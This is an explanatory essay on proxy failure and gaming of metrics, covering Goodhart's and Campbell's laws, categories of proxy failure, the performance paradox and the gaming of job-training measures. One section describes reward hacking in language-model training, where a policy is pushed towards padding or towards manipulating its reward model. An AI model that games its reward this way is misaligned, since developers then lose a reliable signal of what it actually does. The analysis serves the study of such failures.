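# How proxy measures fail over time: from honest correlation to learned gaming

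## What does it mean for a proxy to fail, and can the kind of failure change?

A proxy is a measure that people use in place of a goal they cannot measure directly. Schools use exam scores as a proxy for learning, universities use citation counts as a proxy for the value of research, and AI developers use a numerical reward as a proxy for good behaviour. A proxy fails when people can no longer use it to tell good performance from bad, or when pursuing it brings less of the goal than they would expect from the scores. Writers in economics, machine learning, ecology and the study of academic life have described such failures under many names, and *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (2023) groups them under the term "proxy failure".

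*Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) describes a teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more, and who then announces that part of the grade will depend on how many questions each student asks. The goal is learning, and the proxy is the number of questions. The stakes, meaning the rewards or penalties that depend on the measure, are the grades. Before the announcement, the count was some evidence of who was learning. Afterwards, students have a reason to ask questions whether or not they want the answers, and some of those questions will disrupt the lesson.

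*Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* points out that people build proxies with limited time and money. For example, a standardised test has room for only so many items, and a journal cannot know whether a study will replicate before accepting it. A proxy therefore differs from its goal from the first day, even if nobody games it. Gaming means raising the measure by means chosen for their effect on the measure and not on the goal. It is not obvious that proxies usually fail innocently at first and are gamed only later, once people have worked out how the measure operates.

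### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, told a conference in Sydney that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". His conference paper, *Problems of Monetary Management* (reprinted 1984), is about the UK's troubled experience with a new system of monetary control after 1971. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls the 1975 sentence a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation. The wording most people know, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is Marilyn Strathern's, from 1997, according to FORRT's glossary entry *Goodhart's Law*.

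*What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) stresses that the law concerns regularities that were real but depended heavily on the institutions in force when the data were collected. Goodhart's sentence does not mention cheating, and a regularity can disappear when the institutions change even if everyone behaves honestly.

In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed two "pessimistic laws" that later writers treat as one. The more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Police clearance rates, the share of crimes solved, show both effects. Officers could raise the rate by failing to record complaints, which corrupts the number. They could also reward a burglar for confessing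 to a long list of old burglaries, some of which the burglar probably never committed. This corrupts justice, because the offender who confesses to the most crimes gets the lightest sentence.

According to Manheim, Campbell saw participants exploiting metrics, while Goodhart saw inferences about a system break down when the rules changed. The two views are closer than this suggests, because Goodhart himself later said that people under control will usually have an incentive to adjust their behaviour to meet the target. He also added a point that Campbell's wording leaves out. Authorities that have set a target want to be seen to hit it, so they may join in the gaming by changing their own conduct or overlooking manipulation by the people they regulate.

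### Four ways for the link to break

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms that people had been discussing under one name. It uses "regulator" to mean anyone who uses a measure to steer a system. The regulator cares about a goal G but can see only a proxy M, so they accept only cases where M is above some threshold. A regulator who raises the threshold selects more strictly.

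*Regressional failure* comes from noise. The simple model is M = G + noise. Cases with a very high M tend to have a high G, but they also tend to have had lucky noise, so G falls short of what M suggests. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a study of AI training, give the size of the shortfall when goal and noise are independent and normally distributed:

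expected G = average G + (M − average M) × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(noise))

Suppose that pupils' true attainment averages 60 with a variance of 100, and that an exam adds noise averaging zero, also with a variance of 100. True attainment then accounts for half the variance in scores. If a pupil scores 80, which is 20 points above the average, the best estimate of their true attainment is 70. The other ten points are, on average, luck. If the exam's noise had a variance of only 25, the estimate would be 76.

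The pupil with 80 is still probably stronger than the pupil with 75. Gao and colleagues conclude more generally that if this were the only problem, the goal would keep rising with the proxy, only more slowly. If the goal starts to fall, there must be another cause, or the noise must have a different distribution. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) describes earlier formal work in which the outcome depends on whether extreme values are more common in the goal or in the discrepancy between goal and proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant regard regressional failure as unavoidable because every inexact measure has it.

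*Extremal failure* happens when selection pushes the measure into a range where its old relation to the goal no longer holds. Sometimes the regulator's model was too simple, such as a straight line that fitted the observed range well enough but missed a curve that matters only further out. Other times the relation changes at a boundary. Manheim and Garrabrant write this as G = M + x when M is at or below some value a, and G = M + y when M is above it. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limits. In the classroom, three questions from a student may well be a better sign than one, but thirty would leave no time for the lesson.

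*Causal failure* requires the regulator to intervene in the system as well as select from it. Suppose curiosity leads students both to ask questions and to learn. A teacher can then find good learners by picking out the students who ask the most questions, but making everyone ask three questions raises the count without making anyone more curious. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish interventions on a cause shared by the goal and the measure, on a step in the causal chain between them, and on the measure itself. Their example of the first is two tests whose scores are usually correlated. If a teacher drills general test-taking skill, which helps students on both tests, the scores will probably become less correlated. Causal failure can happen even when the regulator understands the system correctly. For example, windmills slow the wind, so using an accurate map of wind speeds to site many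 windmills can make the map out of date.

*Adversarial failure* involves another agent with aims of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant give two main versions. In one, which they link to Campbell's law, the regulator's measure is M = G + X, where X is error, and the agent favours cases in which a large X coincides with what the agent wants. When the regulator later selects for high M, some of the selected cases have a large X, and these also serve the agent's goal. The other version is the "cobra effect", named after a story, possibly untrue, that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. Here the regulator rewards a high M, so the agent wants that as well as its original goal. The agent then raises M by changing some cause of it that the regulator had ignored or assumed to be constant, as the student does by asking pointless questions for marks.

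Manheim and Garrabrant define regressional, extremal and causal failure by how the link between measure and goal breaks, and adversarial failure by who breaks it. (Causal failure also involves a particular actor, the regulator, but its distinguishing feature is the intervention.) They acknowledge that the categories therefore overlap, since an agent can worsen the ordinary noise, push the measure into an extreme range or interfere with its causes. In one of their examples, the label depends entirely on the actor's role. A teacher who alters test scores commits a causal failure if the teacher is the regulator, and an adversarial one if the teacher is an agent being assessed by someone else. This leaves open whether a failure should be named after its origin or its later mechanism.

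The categories also don't specify when each kind of failure happens. M = G + noise has no term for time, and Manheim and Garrabrant don't claim that any kind comes first, only that they often occur together. But the way a proxy fails can change from one category to another. The teacher's count might mislead in September because shy students learn without speaking, and in December because the talkative ones have found out what earns marks.

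### The staging claim and its rivals

The staging claim is the hypothesis that proxies usually fail first without gaming, then through gaming as actors learn the measure. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, work with a formal version in which a statistician fits a prediction model to clean data from one group of people, then publishes it. The next group knows the formula and can inflate the characteristics it uses, at a cost. If a characteristic has weight b in the formula, and inflating it by a costs ca²/2, each person inflates it by b/c and raises their predicted outcome by b²/c. Doubling the weight thus quadruples the error. Everyone in this version inflates by the same amount, so a statistician who knows the costs can subtract the error and predict as well as before, but the effort people put into inflating their figures is wasted.

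This shows how clean data could give way to gamed data, but not that this usually happens, because Hennessy and Goodhart assume that the first group's data are clean. Their second group also games perfectly from the start, without having to learn how.

A test of the claim against real histories has to measure time from when stakes were attached to the measure, which may be long after its invention. Early on, noise, an unfamiliar range or changed circumstances alone should explain the gap between proxy and goal, and the gap should be about as large among people who gain nothing from a high score as among those who do. Later, an additional gap should appear. It should grow as people gain experience with the measure, be widest where the stakes are highest, and involve features specific to the measure, such as the question types that an exam uses most often. An audit measure, a second indicator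 of the same goal that carries no stakes, should lag further and further behind the proxy.

Evidence against the claim would include gaming in the first round under stakes, a gap that stays flat or shrinks as people gain experience, or late failures unrelated to the people measured. Because the claim is about what usually happens, it would take a series of contrary cases to refute it.

One rival pattern is gaming from the start. Campbell describes an experiment in Texarkana in which outside contractors taught struggling pupils and were paid according to each pupil's gain in test scores. The contractors taught the answers to specific items on the final test, with no visible honest stage beforehand. They may have already learned elsewhere how to game tests, but defending the staging claim this way would protect it from almost any case of early gaming. The case also shows that failures can come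 to light in a different order from the one in which they happen. An outside evaluator caught the contractors, and without one the first year's gains might have passed for honest.

Another possibility is that noise, shifting circumstances and gaming are all present in every period. This is perhaps the hardest possibility to distinguish from the staging claim, because noise never goes away. The two differ in whether gaming accounts for a growing share of the gap.

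Finally, a measure may never be gamed. It may fail because the world changed, or it may keep working. Campbell thought that the US census and cost-of-living index were relatively immune to distortion. He contrasted Chicago's census figures, which were widely trusted despite having few safeguards, with its heavily guarded but widely suspected vote counts. He explained that votes had always decided jobs, money and power, whereas until recently nobody had used the census for political decisions. This is decent evidence that stakes matter, though Campbell called the evidence for his laws "predominantly anecdotal". We can learn little from it about timing, because it compares a measure that had stakes with one that had none, rather than the early and later years of a single measure.

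### Training on a reward

AI training has the same ingredients. The *policy* is the model being trained, such as a language model that writes responses to prompts. Each response receives a numerical score, the *reward*. Where no simple rule can score a response, developers first train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict human judgements. People compare pairs of responses, and the reward model learns to score them so that a larger gap between two scores means people are more likely to prefer the higher-scoring response. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) identifies this as the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning comparisons into scores. The policy then writes many responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's internal numerical settings to make high-scoring responses slightly more likely. This adjustment is a *gradient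 update*, and training repeats it many times. The reward is the proxy, what people want is the goal, and the updates push the policy to raise the proxy, as stakes push a student or a contractor. Overoptimisation is training past the point at which more proxy reward brings less of the goal.

What would count as gaming is less clear here. Gao and colleagues reserve adversarial failure for a policy that "actively manipulates the proxy", and in 2022 they judged the models in their experiments too weak to do so, while warning that more capable ones might. But a gradient update strengthens whatever scored well, regardless of why. If the reward model has learned to score long answers higher, the policy will drift towards padding, much as a student might pad an essay for a marker who likes length. Unlike the student, who knows about the marker, the policy may have no representation of the reward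 model.

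## Why do performance measures lose information as they are used?

In 1994 Marshall Meyer, a sociologist at the Wharton School, and Vipin Gupta gave what is now a well-known account in organisation theory of why performance measures lose information as they are used. They argued that people who work under a measure end up with similar scores on it, so managers can no longer use it to tell good performance from bad. Managers then look for new measures, and the ones they adopt correlate only weakly with the old ones. Meyer and Gupta called this the "performance paradox", because organisations keep control of their members without ever settling what performance is. In *Rethinking Performance Measurement* (2002), Meyer calls the loss of information the "use-it-and-lose-it principle".

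It makes sense that new measures correlate weakly with old ones, since a measure that ranked everyone in the same order as its predecessor would add no information. Meyer notes that common measures of business success, such as profitability, market share, customer satisfaction and operating efficiency, also correlate weakly and sometimes negatively with one another across large numbers of firms.

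In *The Secrets That Lay Behind Improved Corporate Performance*, a 1997 article for the Indian newspaper Business Standard, Meyer gives examples of measures being replaced. Hospitals had moved from occupancy rates to death and illness rates for particular diseases, and in baseball contract negotiations, statistics such as on-base percentage had largely replaced batting averages. Meyer's chapter in *Business performance measurement* (Neely, 2002) cites surveys of American companies, answered mostly by accountants. The share of respondents who had taken part in changing their company's measurement system rose from 35% in 1992 to 63% in 1996. The share who rated their measures less than adequate or poor also rose, from 35% to 43%.

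These surveys are weak evidence that measures lose information as they are used. The 1992 survey covered 350 large companies and the 1996 survey about 1,300, many of them small, so part of the increase may come from the change in sample. Companies also change their measures for other reasons, such as to find early signs of future profit, which Meyer discusses at length.

### The four processes

Meyer and Gupta attribute running down to four processes. In *positive learning*, people get better at what the measure records, and the differences between them shrink. Their example is the batting average, the share of a baseball player's at-bats that end in a hit. No major-league player has averaged .400 since 1941. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that this was a sign of better play, because the gap between ordinary and outstanding hitters had narrowed.

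Baseball Prospectus' *The Myth of the Golden Age* sets out Gould's argument that the league-wide batting average stayed roughly constant because pitchers and fielders improved along with hitters, and because officials adjusted the rules whenever one side gained too much. The improvement therefore narrowed the spread of players' averages but barely changed their level. A .400 average was 2.7 standard deviations above the mean in the 1920s and 3.98 in the 1990s. If batting averages followed a normal distribution exactly, about one player in 290 would reach .400 in the 1920s and one in 29,000 in the 1990s.

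*Perverse learning*, or gaming, happens when people learn what the measure counts and manipulate the count. Meyer describes workers who learn to meet their production quotas exactly, by hiding their surplus or sharing it with slower colleagues. Their reported output is then much the same even when their actual output differs.

*Selection* means that an organisation replaces poor performers with better ones. Baseball clubs built a "farm system" of minor-league teams, which let them screen players before promoting them. This can shrink the differences among major-league players even if no individual player improves.

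Finally, *suppression* means that an organisation ignores or hides differences that persist. Meyer and Gupta's example is New York City's school system, where test scores varied greatly between schools. Some administrators wanted to report results in a way that would have made the schools much harder to tell apart.

### Evidence that scores converge

Batting averages provide the longest record. Albert (2026), in *Contact, Power, and Balls in Play*, analysed 20,357 player-seasons between 1901 and 2019. The standard deviation of batting averages was 0.037 in the 1900s, 0.030 in the 1940s and 0.029 in the 2010s, so nearly all the narrowing happened in the first half of the period. This fits the claim that measures lose variance, but fits less well with Meyer's claim that organisations seek new measures when that happens. Batting averages had already been about this uniform for half a century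 when Meyer reported that clubs had turned to other statistics.

Meyer reports similar narrowing in three other fields. *Rethinking Performance Measurement* compares average occupancy and length of stay in non-profit, for-profit and government hospitals. It also compares the ten best and ten worst nuclear power plants on the number of emergency reactor shutdowns ("scrams") and how often their safety systems activated. For money market funds, which invest in short-term debt, it tracks the standard deviation of yields.

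Some of these comparisons are less informative than others. The averages for three types of hospital can converge even if individual hospitals differ as much as before. The number of shutdowns cannot fall below zero, so if shutdowns become rare everywhere, the gap between the best and worst plants has to narrow. A fund's yield is a large part of what its investors want, so it is hardly a proxy. The cases show that convergence is common, but they don't show what caused it.

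Performance measures do not always lose information as they are used. Meyer and Gupta noted that turmoil in commercial banking made measures more informative, because bankers could no longer rely on what they had learned in calmer years.

### Losing correlation without gaming

A measure can lose much of its correlation with performance even if nobody games it. Suppose, as a simple model, that a score is true performance plus noise, and that scores correlate 0.70 with true performance. The square of the correlation, 0.49, is the share of the variance in scores that comes from true performance. If scores have a variance of 100, then 49 comes from true performance and 51 from noise. True performance therefore has a standard deviation of 7, the square root of 49.

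Now suppose that the weaker performers catch up and this standard deviation halves to 3.5. The variance of true performance falls to 12.25, while the noise stays at 51:

new correlation = √(12.25 / (12.25 + 51)) ≈ 0.44

Statisticians call this effect restriction of range. The measure is as accurate about each person as before, but people now differ less in what it measures. A manager looking only at the scores might not notice much, because their standard deviation falls by just a fifth, from 10 to about 8. But for someone who scores ten points above average, the best estimate of their true performance falls from 4.9 points above average to 1.9, so a bonus for top scorers now mostly rewards luck.

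The same arithmetic connects two meanings of "performance paradox". Meyer and Gupta used the term for weak correlations between measures, whereas *The Performance Paradox in the Public Sector* (van Thiel and Leeuw, 2002) defines it as a weak correlation between indicators and performance itself. If two measures each correlate 0.70 with performance and their errors are unrelated, they correlate 0.49 with each other. If the spread of true performance halves while the errors stay the same, that figure drops to about 0.19. Two good measures of the same thing can therefore look almost unrelated because the performers have become more similar.

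Albert took the logarithm of each batting average in a real data set, estimated how much variance chance alone would produce, and subtracted that from the total variance to find the variance due to ability. The correlations in the last row follow from these figures.

| | 1900s | 1940s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of scores | 0.0195 | 0.0119 | 0.0122 |
| Variance due to ability | 0.0131 | 0.0059 | 0.0059 |
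| Variance due to chance | 0.0064 | 0.0060 | 0.0063 |
| Implied correlation of score with ability | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Chance contributed about the same amount throughout, so the whole loss came from players becoming more similar in ability. A separate check gives a similar result for recent years. Between 2004 and 2025, players' batting averages in one season typically correlated 0.44 with their averages in the next. If ability is stable from year to year, this implies a correlation of about 0.66 between a season's average and ability.

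Albert thinks Gould's explanation is incomplete. A batting average is the product of two rates, the share of at-bats that don't end in a strikeout and the share of those that become hits. Between the 1900s and the 2010s, the variance of ability roughly halved for the second rate, as Gould would have expected, but grew more than fourfold for the first. These two changes almost cancel out. Averages stayed close together in the 2010s because of a trade-off that emerged with the home run, in which powerful hitters tend to strike out more but get hits in more of their other at-bats. When Albert applies the 1900s relationship between the two rates to the 2010s figures, the spread of averages returns almost exactly to its 1900s level.

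The figures for the decades in between support Gould more. By the 1940s the spread of ability had fallen to its modern level, and about four-fifths of that fall came from hitters becoming more alike in the second rate. The trade-off mattered more later, when it kept averages from spreading out again as differences in strikeouts grew. Neither change looks like gaming. A hitter who accepts more strikeouts in exchange for home runs is probably not trying to inflate his batting average.

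### How the processes fit Goodhart's law

Of Manheim and Garrabrant's four kinds of failure, perverse learning is clearly the adversarial kind. The other processes are a worse fit.

Positive learning resembles regressional failure in that luck accounts for more of the difference between scores. But regressional failure leaves the goal lower than expected, while positive learning raises it as managers wanted, and that success makes the measure useless for ranking people. Dropping such a measure may even be a mistake. If every nuclear plant has very few emergency shutdowns, counting them no longer helps a regulator find the worst plant, but operators may be careful partly because the regulator counts shutdowns.

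Selection is closer to regressional failure, because both come from choosing people on a noisy score. But Meyer and Gupta ask how well the measure will sort the people who remain, and that loss can be modest. In the example above, if an employer dismissed everyone with a below-average score, the correlation would fall from 0.70 to about 0.63 at the next assessment, and the workforce would be better.

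The classification of suppression depends on who does it. A school that conceals its own poor results is acting as an adversary of the authority that measures it. If the authority blurs the results, the closest category is causal failure, because the user of the measure has interfered with it. But this category fits poorly, since the original scores may be as informative as before and the authority has only stopped anyone from using them.

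Extremal failure has no clear counterpart among the four processes, although positive learning can end in something similar. Several companies told Meyer that customer satisfaction had passed 90% and that they expected no further improvement. Scores that close to the top of the scale leave little room to show a real gain.

### Unintended and deliberate paradoxes

Van Thiel and Leeuw distinguish paradoxes that arise unintentionally from those that organisations cause deliberately. Their example of the unintentional kind is the Dutch police. The percentage of crimes solved was falling, which suggested that the police were getting worse, yet the authorities were arresting, prosecuting and punishing more offenders. Wiebrens and Essers traced the discrepancy to changes in crime. Crime had become more violent, but the indicator gave serious and minor offences equal weight. The police were also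 arresting more people who had committed a crime together, such as groups of vandals, so five arrests that might once have solved five burglaries might now solve one case of a broken shop window.

Wiebrens and Essers concluded that the indicator was at fault and needed replacing. The number of arrests is also an imperfect measure, since it could rise while the police fell behind a faster increase in crime. But if their explanation is right, the clearance rate, which Campbell had shown officers inflating, now made the police look worse than they were because crime had changed. In that case, none of Meyer and Gupta's four processes was responsible, since the police had not converged in performance, learned to manipulate the figure or hidden anything.

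An example of deliberate manipulation comes from the British National Health Service, which had agreed that no patient should wait more than two years for an operation. Average waiting times fell. But the clock started only at the patient's first hospital consultation, and hospitals were postponing consultations. A patient who had waited three months for a consultation and then 27 for surgery might now wait nine months and then 21. The recorded wait would be six months shorter, but the total wait would still be two and a half years.

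Van Thiel and Leeuw's category of "unintended" paradoxes includes some gaming. One example is teachers who help pupils to cheat because school budgets and salaries depend on test results. Another is employment agencies that are supposed to help the people who most need it but are assessed on how many clients they place. Some agencies choose the clients who are easiest to place, a practice known as "cream skimming". Van Thiel and Leeuw first call this an unintended result of the indicators, and later use it to illustrate deliberate manipulation. Both descriptions can be true, because the people who chose the indicator did not want cream skimming and the people who do it know what they are doing. For the staging claim, the conduct of the people being measured is what matters.

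Van Thiel and Leeuw also argue that a deliberate paradox can occur only where the conditions for an unintended one already exist. For example, hospitals could exploit the waiting-time target only because the clock started late. This argument doesn't support the staging claim, because it concerns what gaming requires and leaves open when gaming begins. The target had this flaw from its first day, so hospitals could have exploited it almost immediately.

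Meyer and Gupta's theory doesn't give an order for the four processes either. They hold that measures lose variance over time, and the four processes are separate ways this can happen, which can operate together. In baseball, players were learning while clubs were selecting. The theory is compatible with people making the easy real improvements first and turning to gaming when these run out, but also with people gaming first because it takes less effort.

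### Telling gaming from improvement

A loss of variance does not show whether performance improved or the measure was gamed, because either can cause scores to converge. In *The running down of performance measures*, a chapter of the same book, Meyer accepts that improvement in a measure usually shrinks differences "with or without accompanying improvement in performance".

Gaming doesn't always narrow the spread of scores, though. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 10, and half the people, strong and weak performers alike, find a trick that adds ten points. The standard deviation rises to about 11.2, and a correlation of 0.70 with true performance drops to about 0.63. Once everyone has learned the trick, both figures return to their original values, but every score is ten points too high. The spread would narrow if weak performers gamed the most, or if everyone aimed for the same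 quota. Someone who looked only at the spread could therefore miss gaming completely or mistake honest progress for it.

Other evidence is needed to tell whether players really improved, and in baseball some of it comes from pitchers, who also had to bat. Clubs choose pitchers for their pitching, so their batting should not have improved much. If other players were really getting better, pitchers should have fallen further behind them as batters. Baseball Prospectus found that they did, and that the gap grew more than twice as fast before about 1946 as afterwards. This is good evidence of real improvement, and its timing matches the period when batting averages converged.

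Few organisations have such a convenient comparison, and according to Meyer's Business Standard article, managers usually don't try to separate improvement from gaming. They look for a new measure on which people still differ and which nobody can game immediately. This may be sensible management, but dropping a measure as soon as its scores bunch together ends the record, so nobody can later find out whether honest improvement would have given way to gaming.

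## How do people learn to game a measure?

Gaming a measure takes effort, and people's effort is limited. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) is an influential economic account of how people divide their effort when only some of their work counts towards their pay. At the time, Americans were arguing over whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters thought this would make teachers work harder, while opponents thought teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing to drill the basic skills that standardised exams cover.

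In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employer gives a worker several tasks but can attach a bonus only to what it can observe. If the tasks compete for the same hours, the worker moves time to whichever pays more. For example, a homeowner who hires a building contractor can measure whether the job finishes on time, but not courtesy, helpful advice or attention to detail. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the job is worthless without some of this unmeasured care. They also assume that the contractor doesn't mind working up to a certain limit and will divide that time however the homeowner asks. Under a fixed fee, the homeowner therefore gets both care and punctuality. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, gives the contractor a reason to spend every hour on speed, so the best contract has no bonus.

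This result depends on the tasks competing for the worker's effort. If the effort one task takes doesn't depend on how much the worker does of the other, the employer can set each bonus separately. If teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach advanced ones, a bonus for the basic skills helps with both.

Neglecting unmeasured work is not quite gaming, because the homeowner does want the job to finish on time. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a clearer case, a South Carolina teacher caught in 1989 giving her geography classes answers to a statewide test. A model of how people learn to game a measure has to treat gaming as a separate activity that people can get better at.

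### A model with gaming skill

Suppose that an agent puts effort *a* into real work and effort *g* into gaming, and that the score is

score = a + kg

Here *k* is the agent's skill at gaming, meaning the number of points one unit of gaming adds. A unit of real work always adds one point. Each point is worth *s*, the stake, and the cost of effort is ½(a + g)², so each extra unit of either activity is more tiring than the last.

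A unit of real work earns s, a unit of gaming earns sk, and both take the same effort. While k is below 1, the agent does only real work and stops when the effort of one more unit would outweigh the reward s, so the amount of real work is a = s. Once k passes 1, the agent only games, the amount of gaming is g = sk, and the score is sk².

The result is different if the two activities don't compete. Suppose the cost is ½a² + ½g², perhaps because someone else in the office does the gaming. Real effort then stays at s for any k, gaming is again sk, and the score is s + sk². The table compares the two cases for a stake of 10.

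| Gaming skill k | Shared cost: real effort | Shared cost: score | Separate costs: real effort | Separate costs: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 12.5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 18.1 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 12.1 | 10 | 22.1 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 22.5 | 10 | 32.5 |

With a shared cost, real effort drops from 10 to zero as k passes 1, but the score stays at 10 up to that point and then climbs without a jump, so a manager would see steady results followed by improvement. With separate costs, the score overstates real work by a growing amount, but gaming doesn't harm the goal. Many real cases probably lie in between. If the cost is ½a² + ½g² + ½ag, for example, gaming starts when k passes 0.5, and real effort falls steadily to zero at k = 2.

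An organisation might see a gradual decline even with a fully shared cost, because its members would pass k = 1 at different times.

The claim that an honest period comes before gaming fits this model if k starts below 1 and rises with experience. If k starts above 1, there is no honest period.

In the shared-cost version, the size of the stake affects how much the agent games, but not whether it games. If gaming is hard to learn, though, the stake can affect both. The agent's reward minus the cost of effort is ½s² without gaming and ½s²k² with it. Gaming with k = 1.2 therefore adds 22 at a stake of 10, and 88 at a stake of 20. Doubling the stake quadruples the gain from learning to game, so higher stakes could make gaming start sooner.

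### When people differ in gaming ability

Hennessy and Goodhart's statistician could correct for gaming because everyone gamed equally. That correction fails when some people are better at gaming than others. In *Muddled Information*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) model each person as having a "natural action", what they would do if nobody were judging them by it, and a "gaming ability", which determines how easily they can exceed it. As the stakes rise, people's actions reveal more about their gaming ability and less about their natural action.

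A simple version appears in Frankel and Kartik's *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019):

observed action = natural action + m × β × gaming ability

Here β is the weight that a decision-maker puts on the action, and m is how easy the action is to manipulate. Suppose that m is 1, that the standard deviation is 10 for natural actions and 5 for gaming ability, and that the two are unrelated. When β is 1, the observed action correlates 0.89 with the natural action and 0.45 with gaming ability. When β is 2, both correlations are 0.71. When β is 4, the correlations are 0.45 with the natural action and 0.89 with gaming ability, so the measure mainly reflects gaming ability.

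A decision-maker can collect new data and choose a new weight, but people then change their behaviour again. In Frankel and Kartik's example, a weight of 1 fits data free of gaming, and the process settles at 0.7, where the weight fits the data it produces. If gaming ability and natural action are unrelated, these figures imply that repeated corrections would move the weight from 1 to about 0.53, then 0.80, then 0.64, and so on towards 0.7. The measure would seem to get alternately worse and better, although nobody's skill at gaming had changed.

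Frankel and Kartik show that the decision-maker would do better to commit to a lower weight, say 0.6, because people would game less. The data would then justify about 0.75, so the decision-maker would be deliberately underusing them. This commitment may be hard to keep in a competitive market, since any one bank that ignored useful credit information would lose out to its rivals.

But higher stakes don't always make a measure less informative. *Stakes and Signals* compares similar Brazilian students who took the same standardised test either as a low-stakes school accountability exam or as a high-stakes admission exam for top universities. The gap in scores between rich and poor students was wider on the high-stakes exam, as one would expect if richer students prepared more for it. Yet the high-stakes scores better predicted how students did at university. Perhaps the resources and habits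 that help students prepare for an exam also help them at university. In slides on their model, Frankel and Kartik (2020) note that higher stakes make a measure more informative if the decision-maker wants to find people with high gaming ability. The Brazilian results are good evidence that higher stakes can make a measure better at prediction, though in this case they also made it less fair.

### What makes people better at gaming

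Experience is the most obvious way people learn to game a measure. Courty and Marschke (2003) argue in *Making Government Accountable* that managers and staff learn from their daily work how to influence a measure, while its designers are too far away to see this.

Tactics can also spread. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (2019) gives the example of credit scores, which depend partly on the share of available credit a person uses. Someone can improve this figure by splitting the same spending across several cards, without becoming any less likely to default. Discovering this might take years, but anyone who hears about it can do it immediately. People can also pay others to game a measure for them, as Amazon sellers do when they buy fake reviews.

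Predictable measures are easier to learn to game, because a trick that worked last year will work again. According to *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, Google became more secretive about its search algorithm when retailers manipulated its results, although many retailers wanted more openness. But secrecy also makes it harder for honest people to know what they should be doing.

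Staff turnover could raise or lower an organisation's skill at gaming a measure. Experienced people take their tricks with them when they leave, though they may teach them to colleagues in their next job. But if an organisation keeps its high scorers and replaces the rest, its average gaming skill can rise even if no individual learns anything.

People can game a measure as soon as it takes effect if they already know of a loophole, for example because an earlier measure had the same one. They can also do so if they learn of the measure in advance, because they then have time to practise.

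### The job-training centres

Courty and Marschke studied a US government programme in which both the people being measured and those designing the measures learned from experience. Under the Job Training Partnership Act of 1982, more than 620 local centres trained disadvantaged people, and centres that scored well received modest budget increases. The goal was to raise trainees' earnings above what they would have been without training. Measuring that gain is slow and expensive. An experiment at just 16 centres took seven years and, by one estimate, cost over $21 million. The Department of Labor therefore relied mainly on the share of trainees who had a job on the day their centre closed their case. It compared that share with a standard for each centre, adjusted for local unemployment and the kinds of people enrolled.

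The measures were weak because centres decided when to close a case. Towards the end of an earlier programme, the department had introduced similar measures without tying money to them. It noticed that some trainees stayed enrolled for two or three years after their last contact with the programme. Courty and Marschke think centres were hiding their failures. Some of these cases may have stayed open through neglect, but if Courty and Marschke are right, gaming began before the measures were tied to money. Under the new programme, the department made centres close a case after 90 days without training.

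Centres then used the 90 days to raise their reported employment rates. They typically closed a case on the last day of training if the trainee had a job. If not, they waited until the trainee found one or the 90 days ran out. Courty and Marschke estimate that employment rates would have been 20 percent lower, on average, if centres had reported them on the last day of training.

Courty and Marschke found that, at the end of the financial year, centres closed the cases of unemployed trainees sooner if they were far above their standard or too far below to reach it, and held them back if they were just above it. Suppose a centre has to reach 64%. It has closed 1,000 cases, 660 of them with jobs, and has 50 unemployed trainees still on its books. Closing those 50 cases now would reduce its rate from 66% to about 63%, and it would lose the award. A centre with 720 successes could close all 50,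 still be at nearly 69%, and start the next year without them. It is hard to see how centres would produce this pattern if they were delaying closures to give trainees time to find work.

Courty and Marschke (2004), in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, examined whether the gaming was only a matter of bookkeeping or took resources away from useful work. They found that it harmed the programme's true goal. The centres that gamed most produced the smallest earnings gains per trainee, perhaps because watching the caseload so closely took staff away from training. This finding favours the view that gaming diverted resources, although badly run centres may have both trained people poorly and relied more on timing.

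In 1990 the department switched to measures of employment and earnings over the three months after a case closed. Courty and Marschke surveyed centres in early 1994, and nine of the eleven administrators who answered this part of the survey said case managers had begun tracking trainees throughout those three months. One centre telephoned trainees in weeks 2, 6, 10 and 13. Another called in week 10 and urged anyone out of work to find a job by week 13. Some centres paid for childcare, transport or clothing, or asked employers to be patient. This help may have done some lasting good, but all the administrators said it stopped after the third month. The survey was small and most people answered from memory, so it cannot show how quickly centres learned the new rules.

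A further reform in 2000 extended the follow-up period to six months and added a comparison of trainees' earnings before and after training. The comparison gave centres less reason to choose applicants who would have found good jobs anyway, but it also introduced an error unrelated to gaming. People's earnings tend to dip just before they enter training, so they would probably recover afterwards even if the training were useless.

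Courty and Marschke see these reforms as slow improvements made by trial and error. But Barnow and Smith, who reviewed the evidence on the 1982 programme, conclude that its performance standards did little to increase the programme's effect on employment and earnings, and led centres to try to game the standards.

Gans and Kominers, in *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank*, show that making a measure somewhat harder to game can increase gaming when scores determine pay or credit terms and gaming accounts for most of the variation in scores. People trust the improved measure more, which raises the rewards for gaming it. This doesn't happen when scores only rank people for a fixed number of places. Courty and Marschke suggest a different remedy for the training centres, which is to check trainees' employment on a random date that the centres don't know in advance.

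### Comparing a measure before and after stakes

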